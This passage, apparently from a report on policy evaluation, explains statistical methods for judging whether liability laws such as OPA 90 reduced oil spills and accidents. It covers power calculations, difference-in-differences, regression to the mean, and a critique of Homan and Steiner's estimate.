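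With counts of 50 and 35, the standard error is 0.22. The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357, so the true effect is only 1.62 standard errors below zero. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate will land that far below zero only about 37% of the time, so even a study done correctly would miss the law's effect nearly two times in three. That 37% is the study's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

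Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, which requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Detecting a 30% fall in accidents with this power would take about 150 accidents before the law and 105 after it.

| Expected accidents before the law | Power if the law cuts accidents by 30% | Power if it halves them | Years needed on each side at 5 a year | Years needed on each side at 1 a year |
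|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 24% | 2 | 10 |
| 50 | 37% | 81% | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 63% | 98% | 20 | 100 |
| 150 | 80% | over 99% | 30 | 150 |

These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough in the top row. They also assume Poisson counts. With the extra variance from the negative binomial example, the researcher would need nearly twice as many accidents.

Large platform spills have happened about once a decade since 1974. At that rate, a study would need more than 1,500 years of data from before a law to detect that the law had cut spills by 30%. Waiting for more data would not solve this, because the industry's technology changes in the meantime.

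A study with low power can mislead whether or not its result is significant. If accidents fall from 50 to 35, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 55% fall to an 8% rise. The study would correctly report no significant effect, even though the law might have halved the number of accidents. For a fall from 50 to be significant, the later count must be 32 or lower, a drop of at least 36%. So if the true effect is a 30% fall, any significant estimate will be too large. When journals prefer significant results, published estimates from small samples will therefore tend to overstate the effect.

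Tanker spills are more numerous. Worldwide, spills of 7 tonnes or more fell from 358 in the 1990s to 181 in the 2000s, according to *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* from ITOPF, a shipping industry body that attends spills. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large, and better reporting of small spills would, if anything, have made it look smaller. But many things besides liability law could explain it, including double hulls, and high statistical power doesn't help identify which of them did.

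### What zero accidents prove

Sometimes no accidents are recorded after a law takes effect. If the chance of an accident is *p* each year, the chance of *n* accident-free years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest yearly risk still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use this "rule of three" before calling an operation safe. In published series of keyhole operations where no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

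Thirty years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a rate of one every ten years. The well in the earlier example has a 1% yearly chance of a blowout. Showing that its risk is no higher than 1% would take 300 accident-free years, or one accident-free year at each of 300 similar wells.

US offshore pipelines had no spill of 1,000 barrels or more between 2010 and 2015, while the industry produced about 3.1 billion barrels. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the spill rate is 0.97 per billion barrels. The long-run rate in the previous edition of the ABS report was 0.94, just below that bound, so six years without a large spill don't quite rule out that the rate was unchanged.

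The bound is also easy to misuse. It describes the worst case that fits the data, so a short record produces a high bound even if the true risk is low. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later decisions to be cautious can backfire, and recommends starting from what is already known about the risk. Suppose similar installations had one accident in 100 years of operation. A simple Bayesian calculation adds the 30 clean years and estimates one accident in 130 years, or about 0.8% a year, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10%. The lower figure depends on the installations actually being similar.

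### When one spill outweighs a decade of others

Spill sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous spills account for most of the oil. The 589 platform spills of at least one barrel in US federal waters between 2001 and 2015 had a median size of 3.4 barrels and a mean of 8,365. Without Deepwater Horizon, the mean would be 46. ABS Consulting puts that spill at 4.9 million barrels, an early official estimate that is higher than the court's later figure.

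Average volume is therefore a poor outcome measure for a study of liability. From the 2000s to the 2010s, the number of tanker spills of 7 tonnes or more fell by 65%, from 181 to 63, but the oil lost fell by only 16%, from 196,000 tonnes to 164,000. A single ship, the Sanchi, lost 113,000 tonnes after a collision off Shanghai in 2018. Without that collision, the volume would have fallen by about 74% under the same safety policies. Volume also doesn't measure damage very well, since the Sanchi's cargo was a light oil that did less environmental harm than some crude spills of similar size.

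More data may not help much. Suppose that spills ten times as large are one-tenth as common. Each tenfold range of sizes then contributes the same total volume, so the average keeps rising as a longer record takes in larger spills. Researchers can get stable results by using the median or leaving out the largest spill, as ABS Consulting does in part of its analysis. But catastrophic spills cause the vast majority of oil-spill damage, according to Resources' *Managing the Risks of Deepwater Drilling*, so a study that leaves them out doesn't address the problem that liability was meant to solve.

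Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the largest events on record and extends it to sizes that have occurred once or never. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management uses it to estimate how often spills of more than 1 million barrels occur. Platforms had one spill of that size in the 52 years to 2015. That record alone is compatible with a rate anywhere from one every nine years to one every 2,000 years. Including the other large spills narrows this range.

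How far it narrows depends on the shape of the curve, which researchers must estimate from a handful of spills. If the frequency of spills above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, one in 100 spills over 10,000 barrels will exceed a million. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of size, one in ten will. The method also assumes that the same process produces all the events on the curve. That may not hold for Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling in nearly 5,000 feet of water, while every other large platform spill since 1964 happened in less than 300. To evaluate a law, a researcher would also have to fit separate curves to the spills before and after it, leaving even fewer spills for each curve.

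### Near misses and small spills as substitutes

Small accidents are common enough to study, so researchers often use small spills, safety violations or near misses (events that did little harm but came from the same causes as a large accident) instead of disasters. This method works only if the smaller events do have the same causes as disasters.

A blowout usually requires several safeguards to fail together, so near misses in which all but one failed can help estimate the risk. Nuclear regulators use such events in precursor analysis, which estimates how likely each near miss was to become an accident. If the last safeguard fails one time in 50, the event counts as 0.02 of an accident, and analysts add up these fractions. *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* considers the same approach for wells, because the record contains few large spills and nothing close to Deepwater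 Horizon. However, the fractions depend on estimates of how often the remaining safeguards fail, and those estimates may be wrong in the cases that matter.

Small accidents in general are a weaker guide to large ones. ABS Consulting attributes 13 of 19 large offshore pipeline spills to vessels, mostly their anchors and fishing gear, and only two to corrosion or equipment failure. In the early years, equipment failure was the leading cause of pipeline spills of a barrel or more. Better maintenance could therefore have greatly reduced the number of spills with almost no effect on the large ones.

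Chemical plants allow a more direct test. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched worker injury rates at 1,086 US facilities with the chemical accidents they reported for 1996–2000, accounting for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on site. It found only weak evidence that plants with fewer everyday injuries had fewer major accidents. The study counted as major any accident that did $100,000 of damage or forced an evacuation, so most were far from catastrophic. Injury rates that barely predict accidents of this size probably don't predict disasters much better.

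BP made this mistake before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found that BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refining processes were safe. The useful warnings were in the records of near misses, but consultants working for the panel found that BP had failed to learn from these at all five of its US refineries, as the trade magazine ISHN reported.

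Liability adds another difficulty because it gives firms different incentives for small and large accidents. The $2bn firm from the earlier example pays the full cost of a $10m spill but only a fifth of the cost of a $10bn one, so strict liability might make it careful about leaks but do little to prevent blowouts. Raising a liability cap from $75m to $1bn, by contrast, could make blowouts less likely, but it doesn't change what a firm owes for a $10m spill, so a study of small spills could easily find no effect.

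Proxies also depend on inspection and reporting. A regulator finds more violations when it hires more inspectors. Near misses are recorded only if someone at the company writes them down, and a victim's lawyers may later use that document to show that the company knew of the danger. A tougher liability law can therefore reduce recorded near misses by making firms more careful about what they put in writing.

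## Choosing a comparison that isolates the law

Suppose there were 40 large accidents in the ten years before a liability law and 20 in the ten years after it, with the same amount of shipping in both decades. The law's effect is the difference between those 20 accidents and the number that would have happened in the same ten years without the law. Nobody can observe that second number, which economists call a counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from something they can observe. Studies of liability differ mainly in what they use to make that estimate.

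### Before and after, and the earlier trend

A before-and-after study assumes that, without the law, there would have been another 40 accidents after the first 40. Since there were 20, it concludes that the law halved the number. By the formula in the previous section, the standard error of the log rate ratio is √(1/40 + 1/20) = 0.27, and the 95% interval runs from a 14% fall to a 71% fall. The fall is statistically significant, but attributing it to the law assumes that nothing else changed the number of accidents. Over twenty years, radar also improves, old ships are scrapped and coastguards learn from earlier spills, all of which can reduce accidents.

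An interrupted time series allows for some of this. The researcher fits a trend to the years before the law, extends it, and looks for a break at the date of the law. Suppose 24 of the 40 earlier accidents happened in the first five years and 16 in the last five, a fall of a third. If accidents kept falling at that rate, there would be about 11 in the first five years after the law and 7 in the next five, or 18 in total. There were actually 20, so the law seems to have had no effect.

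The trend is uncertain, though, because counts of 24 and 16 are compatible with anything from a 65% fall to a rise of about 25% every five years. The design also assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law and that nothing else important happened on the date of the law.

### Adding a comparison group

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group the law affected with the change in a group it didn't affect. Suppose the 40 and 20 accidents happened in states that changed their law, and the researcher also has accident counts from states that did not.

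| | Ten years before | Ten years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that changed the law | 40 | 20 | −50% |
| Other states | 50 | 40 | −20% |

Accidents fell by 20% where the law stayed the same. The same percentage fall in the first group would have left it with 32 accidents. It had 20, which is 37.5% fewer. The key assumption is "parallel trends", which here means that without the law, accidents would have changed by the same percentage in both groups. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) stress in their guide for researchers, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, that no data can confirm this, because it concerns what would have happened to the first group without the law.

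The new standard error is √(1/40 + 1/20 + 1/50 + 1/40) = 0.35, and the interval runs from a 68% fall to a 23% rise. The more credible estimate is less precise because the other states' counts are also partly due to chance, and it is no longer statistically significant. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) show in *Inference with few treated units* that the uncertainty in such a comparison is the sum of the uncertainty in each group. The before-and-after study avoids the extra uncertainty only by assuming that the background change was exactly zero. Its narrow interval accounts for chance variation in the counts, but not for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

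Adding more comparison states would narrow the interval only partly. Even if the researcher knew that the background fall was exactly 20%, the interval would still run from a 63% fall to a 7% rise.

The researcher must also decide whether to assume parallel trends in percentages or in numbers. Accidents elsewhere fell by 10, so subtracting 10 from 40 gives a counterfactual of 30 instead of 32, and an effect of 33%. The two methods give similar results here because the groups began at similar levels. But suppose the other states had gone from 200 accidents to 160. The percentage method would still give 32, while subtracting 40 would give zero, so the law would appear to have caused all 20 accidents. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, warn that trends that are parallel in logarithms, and so in percentages, are generally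 not parallel in numbers. Percentages usually suit accidents better, since a new radar prevents more collisions in a busy port than in a quiet one. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) argue that every study should justify this choice, explain why the two groups started at different levels, and explain why the cause of that difference would not also affect their trends.

Rare accidents rule out one common shortcut, which is to take the logarithm of each state's yearly count. Many of those counts are zero, and zero has no logarithm. The Poisson model from the previous section avoids this by using the logarithm of the expected count:

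log(expected accidents) = log(exposure) + state effect + year effect + *b* × law

"Law" equals 1 only in states and years where the new rule applies. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for changes common to all of them. In the example, the rate ratio is 0.625. *Effects of Price Regulations on Service Utilization and Public Insurance Costs* (2025), a study of state telehealth laws, uses this kind of model for counts such as hospital stays and relies on the percentage version of parallel trends.

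Weighting can also change the estimated effect. As a teaching example, Baker and colleagues estimate how the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, affected adult deaths. The estimate is an increase of 0.1 deaths per 100,000 when every county counts equally, but a decrease of 2.6 when counties are weighted by population. The first is the effect for the average county, and the second is the effect for the average adult. A study of oil spills must likewise choose whether to estimate the effect for the average port or the average barrel of oil.

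### Laws that arrive at different times

States often adopt similar laws in different years, which is known as staggered adoption. This helps separate the laws' effects from those of a recession or a new technology, which is unlikely to follow the same schedule. But a standard regression can give a badly biased estimate if the law's effect grows over time, as it might if firms replace their equipment slowly.

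Abadie and colleagues give a small numerical example, adapted here to accidents. A law prevents one accident in its first year and four in each later year. State A adopts it in year 2 and state B in year 3, and nothing else changes. Between years 1 and 2, A's accidents fall by one while B's stay the same, so the comparison correctly shows one accident prevented. Between years 2 and 3, B's accidents fall by one, but those in A, which the regression now uses as the comparison, fall by three. The law therefore appears to have caused two accidents in B. The regression averages the two results, giving an estimate that the law *causes* half an accident a year.

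The remedy is to compare each state only with states that have not yet adopted the law, or never do. The error is often smaller in practice. In Abadie and colleagues' data on US divorce laws, the simple regression gave −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people and the average of the year-by-year effects was −0.28. The two estimates were probably close because many states never changed their law. Neither average shows the more interesting result, that divorces rose for several years after the reform and then fell below their expected level.

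### Building a comparison for a single state

When only one state changes its law, there may be no single state similar enough to compare it with. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of other states, say 60% Louisiana and 40% Oklahoma, with weights chosen so that the mix matches the affected state's accident record before the law changed. The estimated effect is the difference in accidents between the state and the mix after the change. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) combines this method with difference-in-differences by testing whether the average gap changes at the date of the policy.

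The method assumes that a mix that matched the past would also have matched the future. It can handle trends that are neither straight nor parallel, but it needs a long and informative record. In a state that averages 4 accidents a year, the count will typically vary by about 2 either way through luck alone. A mix that closely follows those ups and downs has mostly matched noise, so there is no reason for the match to continue.

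### Court rulings that bind some regions

Each US federal court of appeals covers a region, called a circuit, and its rulings bind only the lower federal courts there. If one circuit holds parent companies liable for a subsidiary's pollution and another does not, similar plants face different liability under the same statute. The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* decision addressed such a disagreement, and researchers have used the decision to study chemical plants.

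For this subject, such rulings are probably the best source of comparisons. Judges do not add new inspections or equipment rules to a liability decision. They also usually decide disputes about events from years earlier, so they are less likely than legislators to be reacting to a recent run of accidents. The analysis is still difference-in-differences, so it needs parallel trends. Firms may also expect other circuits to follow the ruling. Plants in the comparison group would then start taking more care too, and the estimate would be too small.

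### Laws passed after a disaster

Legislatures tend to tighten liability after accidents, which alone can make a useless law look effective. In an industry that averages 5 accidents a year, the years with 8 or more average 8.9. If legislators act only after such years, accidents will fall by an average of 44% the next year even if the law has no effect. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high count to be followed by one closer to the average.

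Road engineers know the problem well because they fix junctions that have just had many crashes. The US Federal Highway Administration warns that crashes at such a site would probably have fallen without any work. The World Road Association's *Road Safety Manual* reports a belief that the effect can inflate estimates of a road treatment's benefit by 5% to 30%.

A longer baseline reduces the error. If it includes nine ordinary years and one bad one, a law with no effect appears to cut accidents by only 7%. A researcher can also leave out the period that prompted the law. PIARC describes a study by Mountain, Maher and Fawaz of more than 900 road sites, which separately counted the crashes that happened after a site was chosen but before work began there. The work cannot have caused any fall in crashes during that interval. For OPA 90, the equivalent interval is the 17 months between the Exxon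 Valdez spill and the act, which is too short to show much about large spills.

The US Transportation Research Board's *Illustration of Regression to the Mean* also lists the empirical Bayes method, which pulls an unusual count towards the average of similar places. Suppose a port had 9 spills in a year when similar ports averaged 5. With the negative binomial model from the previous section and an *α* of 0.2, the method weights the two figures equally and estimates the port's underlying rate at 7. An evaluator would then credit the law only with a fall below 7.

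If the disaster happened in the state that passed the law, a comparison group is not enough to isolate the law's effect, because only that state's count would be expected to fall back toward its usual level even without the law. Disasters may also frighten firms into taking more care. A comparison group removes the effect of that fear only if firms in both groups were equally frightened, and after 1989 an Alaskan shipper may have paid more attention than one in Texas.

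### Safety rules in the same law

If a state raises liability and tightens inspections on the same day, difference-in-differences measures their combined effect. Checking for parallel trends before the law won't reveal this problem because, as the economist Jonathan Roth points out, two policies that start together can leave earlier trends parallel and still make later ones diverge.

One remedy is triple differences, which uses a second group in the same states that is affected by the other changes but not by the one under study. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) describes this as adding another difference-in-differences to capture the shocks that break parallel trends. Suppose the 40 and 20 accidents were at oil wells, and the new inspections also covered waste-water wells, whose liability did not change. Suppose also that accidents at waste-water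 wells fell from 40 to 30 in the states with the new law and stayed at 40 elsewhere. Inspections would then seem to have cut accidents by 25%. Dividing 0.625 by 0.75 gives 0.83, which leaves a 17% fall attributable to liability.

That calculation assumes that inspections have the same percentage effect on both kinds of well. It also uses eight counts, and its interval runs from a 67% fall to more than a doubling. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) reports that subtracting one difference-in-differences from another is generally invalid when other characteristics, such as the age of the wells, must also be adjusted for. OPA 90 allows few comparisons of this kind, because its safety rules and new liability mostly applied to the same ships.

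### Firms that act early or go elsewhere

Firms that expect a law may change their behaviour before it takes effect. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied US state caps on punitive damages, which reduce what doctors may have to pay. The number of doctors began to rise before states adopted the caps. Ignoring this early rise, they estimated that caps increased the supply of doctors by 1.1%. When they treated it as anticipation, they estimated an effect of 1.5% to 2.6% after adoption, plus 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before. But states might also have adopted caps for reasons connected with the rise, and Malani and Reif could not sharply separate the two explanations.

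In the oil example, suppose early precautions prevented 4 accidents before the law. The correct baseline is then 44 accidents instead of 40, and the law's effect is 43% instead of 37.5%. Firms may also rush to drill while liability is still low. If 4 of the 40 accidents came from such a rush, the baseline is 36 and the effect is 31%. Baker and colleagues advise dating a policy from its announcement if people respond to it. A researcher can also leave out the years between the first serious bill and the law.

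Risky activity can also move into the comparison group, as when Shell stopped sending its tankers to most US ports. Suppose that without the law there would have been 28 accidents in the first group of states and 35 in the others. The law prevents 3 accidents and moves 5 to the other states, producing the same 20 and 40 as in the earlier example. Difference-in-differences would give an estimate of 12 prevented accidents, though the law prevented only 3. The estimate counts the 5 moved accidents as prevented in the first group. Because they also raise the total in the other states, it understates how much safety would have improved without the law.

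Researchers can measure shipping or drilling in both groups to see whether activity moved, though accident rates can still mislead if the most dangerous operators were the ones that left. They can also leave out neighbouring states, or choose a comparison group too far away to receive the displaced traffic. Adding up accidents in both groups helps check whether the law reduced the total.

### When only a few states change the law

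A rule in one state, such as Texas's bonding requirement for oil producers, may affect thousands of wells, but it is still only one legal change. A local recession or a reorganised inspectorate also affects all of those wells at once. The intervals calculated above account only for chance in individual accidents, so they are too narrow if all the data come from a few states.

Standard software can make this much worse. Alvarez and colleagues simulated a policy that had no effect, applying it to one unit and using 100 others for comparison. A common test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 84% of the time. The regression fits the single unit subject to the policy exactly, so it treats that unit as having no random variation. With five units subject to the policy, the false-positive rate was still 15%.

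A permutation test is one alternative. The researcher pretends that each unaffected state passed the law, estimates its "effect" there, and checks how unusual the real estimate is by comparison. If accidents fell most in the state that passed the law, out of 20 states in total, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 20, or 5%. With one affected circuit out of twelve, the probability cannot be lower than about 8%. The test also assumes that accidents vary about as much in the affected state as in the others, which is doubtful if that state is much larger or smaller.

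### Testing the comparison on earlier years

Researchers can also test a comparison by pretending that the law began earlier than it did. The estimated effect at this placebo date should be close to zero. Suppose that in the decade before the study, accidents fell from 50 to 40 in the states that later changed their law and stayed at 50 elsewhere. The placebo estimate would be a 20% fall, which the law could not have caused. Many researchers would still say the comparison had passed the test, because the estimate is far from statistically significant.

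Passing this test is only weak evidence of parallel trends, because small samples rarely reveal diverging ones. Baker and colleagues recommend asking how large a divergence is plausible and how much it would change the result. If the groups could diverge again by as much as they did at the placebo date, in either direction, the estimated fall of 37.5% becomes a range from 22% to 50%, before allowing for chance. In the Medicaid example, the largest earlier divergence was about 4 deaths per 100,000, so the estimate of 2.6 fewer deaths became a range from 6.6 fewer to 1.4 more.

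Some economists worry that flawed studies that pass placebo tests by luck may be especially misleading. Abadie and colleagues simulated this with their divorce data and found that the tests still reduced bias on balance. *In Defense of the Pre-Test* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) also supports using them. Oil disasters are so few that a failed placebo test is more informative than a passed one.

### A checklist for studies of liability and accidents

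1. Which firms did the law affect, how much more could they owe, and could they have paid it?
2. Does the study count disasters or something more common, and did the reporting rules stay the same?
3. What stands in for the accidents that would have happened without the law, and why should it be a good guide?
4. Did the law follow a disaster, and does the result survive without that period?
5. What other rules changed at the same time, and is there a group that faced only those?
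6. Could firms have acted early, or moved their activity into the comparison group?
7. How many separate legal changes are there, and does the margin of error reflect that number?
8. Do placebo dates and placebo states give estimates near zero, with enough accidents to make the test worthwhile?
9. If the study finds no significant effect, does its interval rule out a large one?

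## Tanker and barge spills after 1990

Oil spills from tankers and tank barges in US waters became much rarer after Congress passed OPA 90. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 4-50* (2012) lists 249 tanker spills and 457 barge spills in 1990. The Federal Highway Administration's *Freight Facts and Figures 2013* lists 26 tanker spills and 67 barge spills in 2011.

Measuring from 1990 makes the act look more effective, though. Tankers had 111 spills in 2000, which is 55% fewer than in 1990 but only 32% fewer than the 164 in 1985. Counts of the smallest spills are also a poor measure of the act's effect. Recorded spills from all other vessels rose from 1,779 in 1990 to 5,220 in 2000, probably because more of their minor leaks were recorded. Studies of the act therefore mostly count larger spills.

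### The estimate of 63%

In *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, Homan and Steiner (2008), who had both worked for the Coast Guard, tried to measure how much of the fall the act caused. They counted petroleum spills from tankers and barges in US waters for each year from 1976 to 2004, a total of 29 annual observations. They ran the analysis once for spills of more than 10,000 gallons (about 238 barrels) and again for spills of more than 1,000 gallons. They used a Poisson model, or a negative binomial model where the counts varied too much for Poisson.

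The model controls for the amount of petroleum shipped through US waters, the number of tankers in the world, their average size, and the real price of imported oil. A high oil price might make owners more careful, because the cargo they stand to lose is worth more. Homan and Steiner also tried including the cost of ship repairs, but it had no significant effect and their data on it began only in 1986.

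Two further variables represent the act. One is a dummy that equals 1 from 1991 onward and 0 before, and the other is the percentage of the world's tankers with double hulls. For spills over 10,000 gallons, the dummy's coefficient is −0.993. Since *e*^(−0.993) is 0.37, the model implies 63% fewer spills in a year after the act than in an earlier year with the same shipping, oil price and double-hull share. The published t-statistic of −4.34 implies a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 76% for this reduction.

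| Data | Spills counted | Change after 1990 | Double hulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Over 10,000 gallons | −63% | Significant reduction |
| Annual | Over 1,000 gallons | −45% | Significant reduction |
| Quarterly | Over 10,000 gallons | −68% | No significant effect |
| Quarterly | Over 1,000 gallons | −52% | Significant reduction |

The dummy is highly significant in all four versions and stays significant in an ordinary regression on logarithms, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to determine what the dummy measures.

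### What the dummy measures

A dummy variable for 1991 onward captures every difference between the two periods that the other variables don't measure. Homan and Steiner describe it as the effect of the act's "non-operational measures", which include improved inspections and audits as well as liability. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that increased liability was a significant factor, but the model can't support this because it has no separate variable for liability. The dummy also captures the effects of the new response plans and whatever shipowners learned from what Exxon had to pay.

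The model has no term for gradual improvement either, although US spills were already falling before 1990. *Update of Occurrence Rates for Offshore Oil Spills* (Anderson, Mayes and LaBelle, 2012) counts 27 crude oil spills of at least 1,000 barrels from tankers in US waters in 1974–1981 and 18 in 1982–1990. Shipments grew, so the number of spills per barrel shipped fell by 47%. A before-and-after study of an imaginary law passed at the end of 1981 would find a statistically significant effect, with an interval from a 5% to a 71% fall. Homan and Steiner's controls might explain some of that early decline, but in their annual model of large spills for the full period, the amount of petroleum shipped is the only control with a significant coefficient.

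The fleet data also fit the question badly. Homan and Steiner could not find long records of the ships that called at US ports, so they used the number, size and hull type of tankers worldwide. Those figures leave out barges, which had more spills in US waters than tankers did and are unaffected by the hull type of tankers.

This matters most for the double-hull result. The double-hull share is assumed to be zero until 1986 and then rises as new ships replace old ones. Anything else that improved steadily after 1990, such as navigation equipment or crew training, would look like an effect of double hulls. For large spills, the estimated double-hull effect disappears in the quarterly data.

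The quarterly results add less evidence than they seem to. Where Homan and Steiner had only annual figures, they created quarterly ones by spreading each year's change over four quarters. This adds observations but no information, which tends to make results look more precise than they are. The quarterly model of large spills also uses only 103 of the 116 quarters. Since the model for 1976–1990 uses all 60 of its quarters, the 13 missing ones must come after the act. They may be missing because they had no large spills, as was probably common by then. If so, leaving them out would make the fall in large spills look smaller than it was.

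### The prediction of 26 spills

Homan and Steiner also estimated how many spills there would have been without the act. They fitted the model only to 1976–1990, then applied it to the later figures for shipping, fleets and prices. For 2004, it predicts 26 spills of more than 10,000 gallons, compared with the 5 that occurred, and 94 spills of more than 1,000 gallons, compared with 7.

The prediction of 26 is based on five coefficients estimated from only 15 annual observations. Three of the four controls appear to matter in those years. Spills rise with the number of tankers and their average size and fall with the price of oil, and the forecast relies on these relationships. Adding the later years shrinks the coefficient on the number of tankers to about an eighth of its earlier value and the other two almost to zero. The act may have weakened the relationships, or they may have been coincidences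 in a short record.

The forecast also implies that spills would have started rising again, since 94 smaller spills would be over 80% more than in 1990. But ITOPF's worldwide count of tanker spills of 7 tonnes or more fell from 64 in 1990 to 25 in 2004. It is hard to believe that US spills would have nearly doubled while the world's fell by more than half. The gap between 26 and 5 shouldn't be read as the number of spills the act prevented.

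### US waters and the rest of the world

The study has no comparison group, but the rest of the world can serve as a rough one. Anderson and colleagues list crude oil tanker spills for US waters and for the whole world, so subtracting the US figures from the world figures gives the spills elsewhere. They also estimate exposure, assuming that half the risk of each imported or exported barrel falls in US waters. The table applies the same assumption to the rest of the world.

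| Period | US spills | US spills per billion barrels | Spills elsewhere | Spills elsewhere per billion barrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1981 | 27 | 2.22 | 107 | 1.49 |
| 1982–1990 | 18 | 1.17 | 68 | 1.16 |
| 1991–1999 | 6 | 0.36 | 56 | 0.68 |
| 2000–2008 | 2 | 0.11 | 19 | 0.18 |

From 1982–1990 to 1991–1999, spills per barrel fell by 69% in US waters and by 41% elsewhere. The US therefore had 48% fewer spills than it would have had if its rate had fallen by the same percentage as the rest of the world's. The US had only six spills in the later period, so the 95% interval for this estimate is wide, from 81% fewer spills to 41% more. After 2000 the two rates fell by similar percentages.

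The US rate was also falling faster than the rate elsewhere before the act. From the first period to the second, it fell by 47%, compared with 22% elsewhere, a relative fall of 33%. If the two rates had kept diverging at that pace, the act and everything else new in 1990 would account for a fall of only 22%, with an interval from an 81% fall to more than a tripling.

The earlier divergence appears only when spills are divided by barrels shipped. The raw number of spills fell by about a third in both places before 1990. Afterwards it fell by 67% in US waters and 18% elsewhere, a 60% fall in US waters relative to elsewhere. So the same data put the relative fall at about a fifth or about three fifths, depending on whether spills rise in proportion to the oil shipped.

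ITOPF's longer series also suggests that the 1990s went unusually well for the US. Worldwide, the number of spills of 7 tonnes or more fell by 42% from the 1970s to the 1980s, 21% from the 1980s to the 1990s, and 49% from the 1990s to the 2000s. The smallest of these three declines came in the 1990s, when large spills in US waters fell by two thirds. The worldwide number has since levelled off, at about 6 a year in the 2010s and 7 a year so far in the 2020s. Six spills in 2024 exceeded 700 tonnes, the most in any year since 1997.

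### What tanker owners owed elsewhere

Most other maritime countries also impose liability for oil spills, so they can't serve as a comparison group without it. They belong to the 1969 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage or its later versions, which the US never joined. Like OPA 90, the convention makes the shipowner strictly liable up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage, and it requires larger tankers to carry insurance. A second convention, agreed in 1971, created a fund that pays claims above the owner's limit. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into the fund according to how much they receive, so their contributions, like the American oil tax, do not reward safety.

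Liability limits were much lower under the international conventions than in the US. For a tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez, the 1969 convention limited the owner's liability to about $17m. A revision agreed in 1992 raised that to roughly $60m, but took effect only in 1996. The limit under OPA 90 was $114m from the start. Owners can also lose the protection of the OPA 90 limit by breaking a federal safety rule, while under the 1992 revision they lose it only if they cause the damage deliberately or recklessly. The conventions pay for reasonable work to restore a damaged coast, but not for the loss of its passive-use value.

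The years 1991–1995 give the most useful comparison, because liability had risen in the US but not yet under the international conventions. Large crude oil spills in US waters fell from 13 in 1986–1990 to 4 in 1991–1995, while those in the rest of the world fell from 40 to 34. Adjusted for the amount of oil shipped, the US rate fell by 54% relative to the rest of the world, but the uncertainty interval runs from an 86% fall to a 53% rise. We would expect this pattern if liability prevented spills, but there were too few spills to establish that it did.

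Even if spills had fallen just as fast abroad, American liability could still have helped to reduce them, because the same ships trade in both places. An owner who retrains its crews for fear of American damages will have fewer accidents off France as well, so comparing American spills with those abroad would miss part of the effect. American law also helped to change the world's fleet. In November 1990 the US proposed double-hull rules to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, which adopted its own version. OPA 90 may therefore have caused some of the fall abroad through its rules on ship design, not through liability.

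A faster fall in US spills may also overstate how many spills liability law prevented, if owners sent their worst ships to countries with lower liability. In 1998, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, looked for signs of this. People in the shipping industry told the committee that the ships calling at US ports had improved, but it could not confirm this from the available data.

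### Double hulls

The rules that replaced single-hull ships cannot explain the decline in tanker spills in the first half of the 1990s, though Anderson and colleagues write that they were most likely the cause of the decline. As the National Academies committee pointed out, the first compulsory retirements of single-hull ships came only in 1995, and the final rules for operating the remaining ones followed in 1996 and 1997. Double-hull tankers rose from 4% of the world fleet in 1990 to just 10% in 1994.

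Double hulls work mainly by holding the oil in after an accident. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors oil shipping in Prince William Sound, says their value is in reducing the size of a spill once the hull has been breached, not in preventing the accident. Coast Guard investigations of individual accidents from 2001 to 2008 were analyzed with Tobit regressions, which suit data in which many accidents spill nothing. Double hulls reduced the oil spilled by an estimated average of 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. These estimates compare ships that have already had an accident, so they cannot show whether double-hull ships have fewer accidents.

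If the 62% applied to every double-hull tanker, their rise from 4% to 10% of the fleet would have reduced the average loss per tanker accident by about 4%, far too little to explain the early fall. Double hulls could explain much more of the decline after 2000, when they were common. The committee estimated that double-hull tankers with a single cargo tank across the full width of the ship would lose about twice as much oil on average as those with divided tanks, although both designs complied with the law.

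### Inspections and fines

Coast Guard enforcement is a more serious rival explanation to liability, because it could have changed quickly. The economist Mark Cohen, who reviewed the research for Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, reports that less oil is spilled when the Coast Guard watches crews transfer it or randomly patrols ports looking for oil on the water. He reports that routine compliance inspections were less effective.

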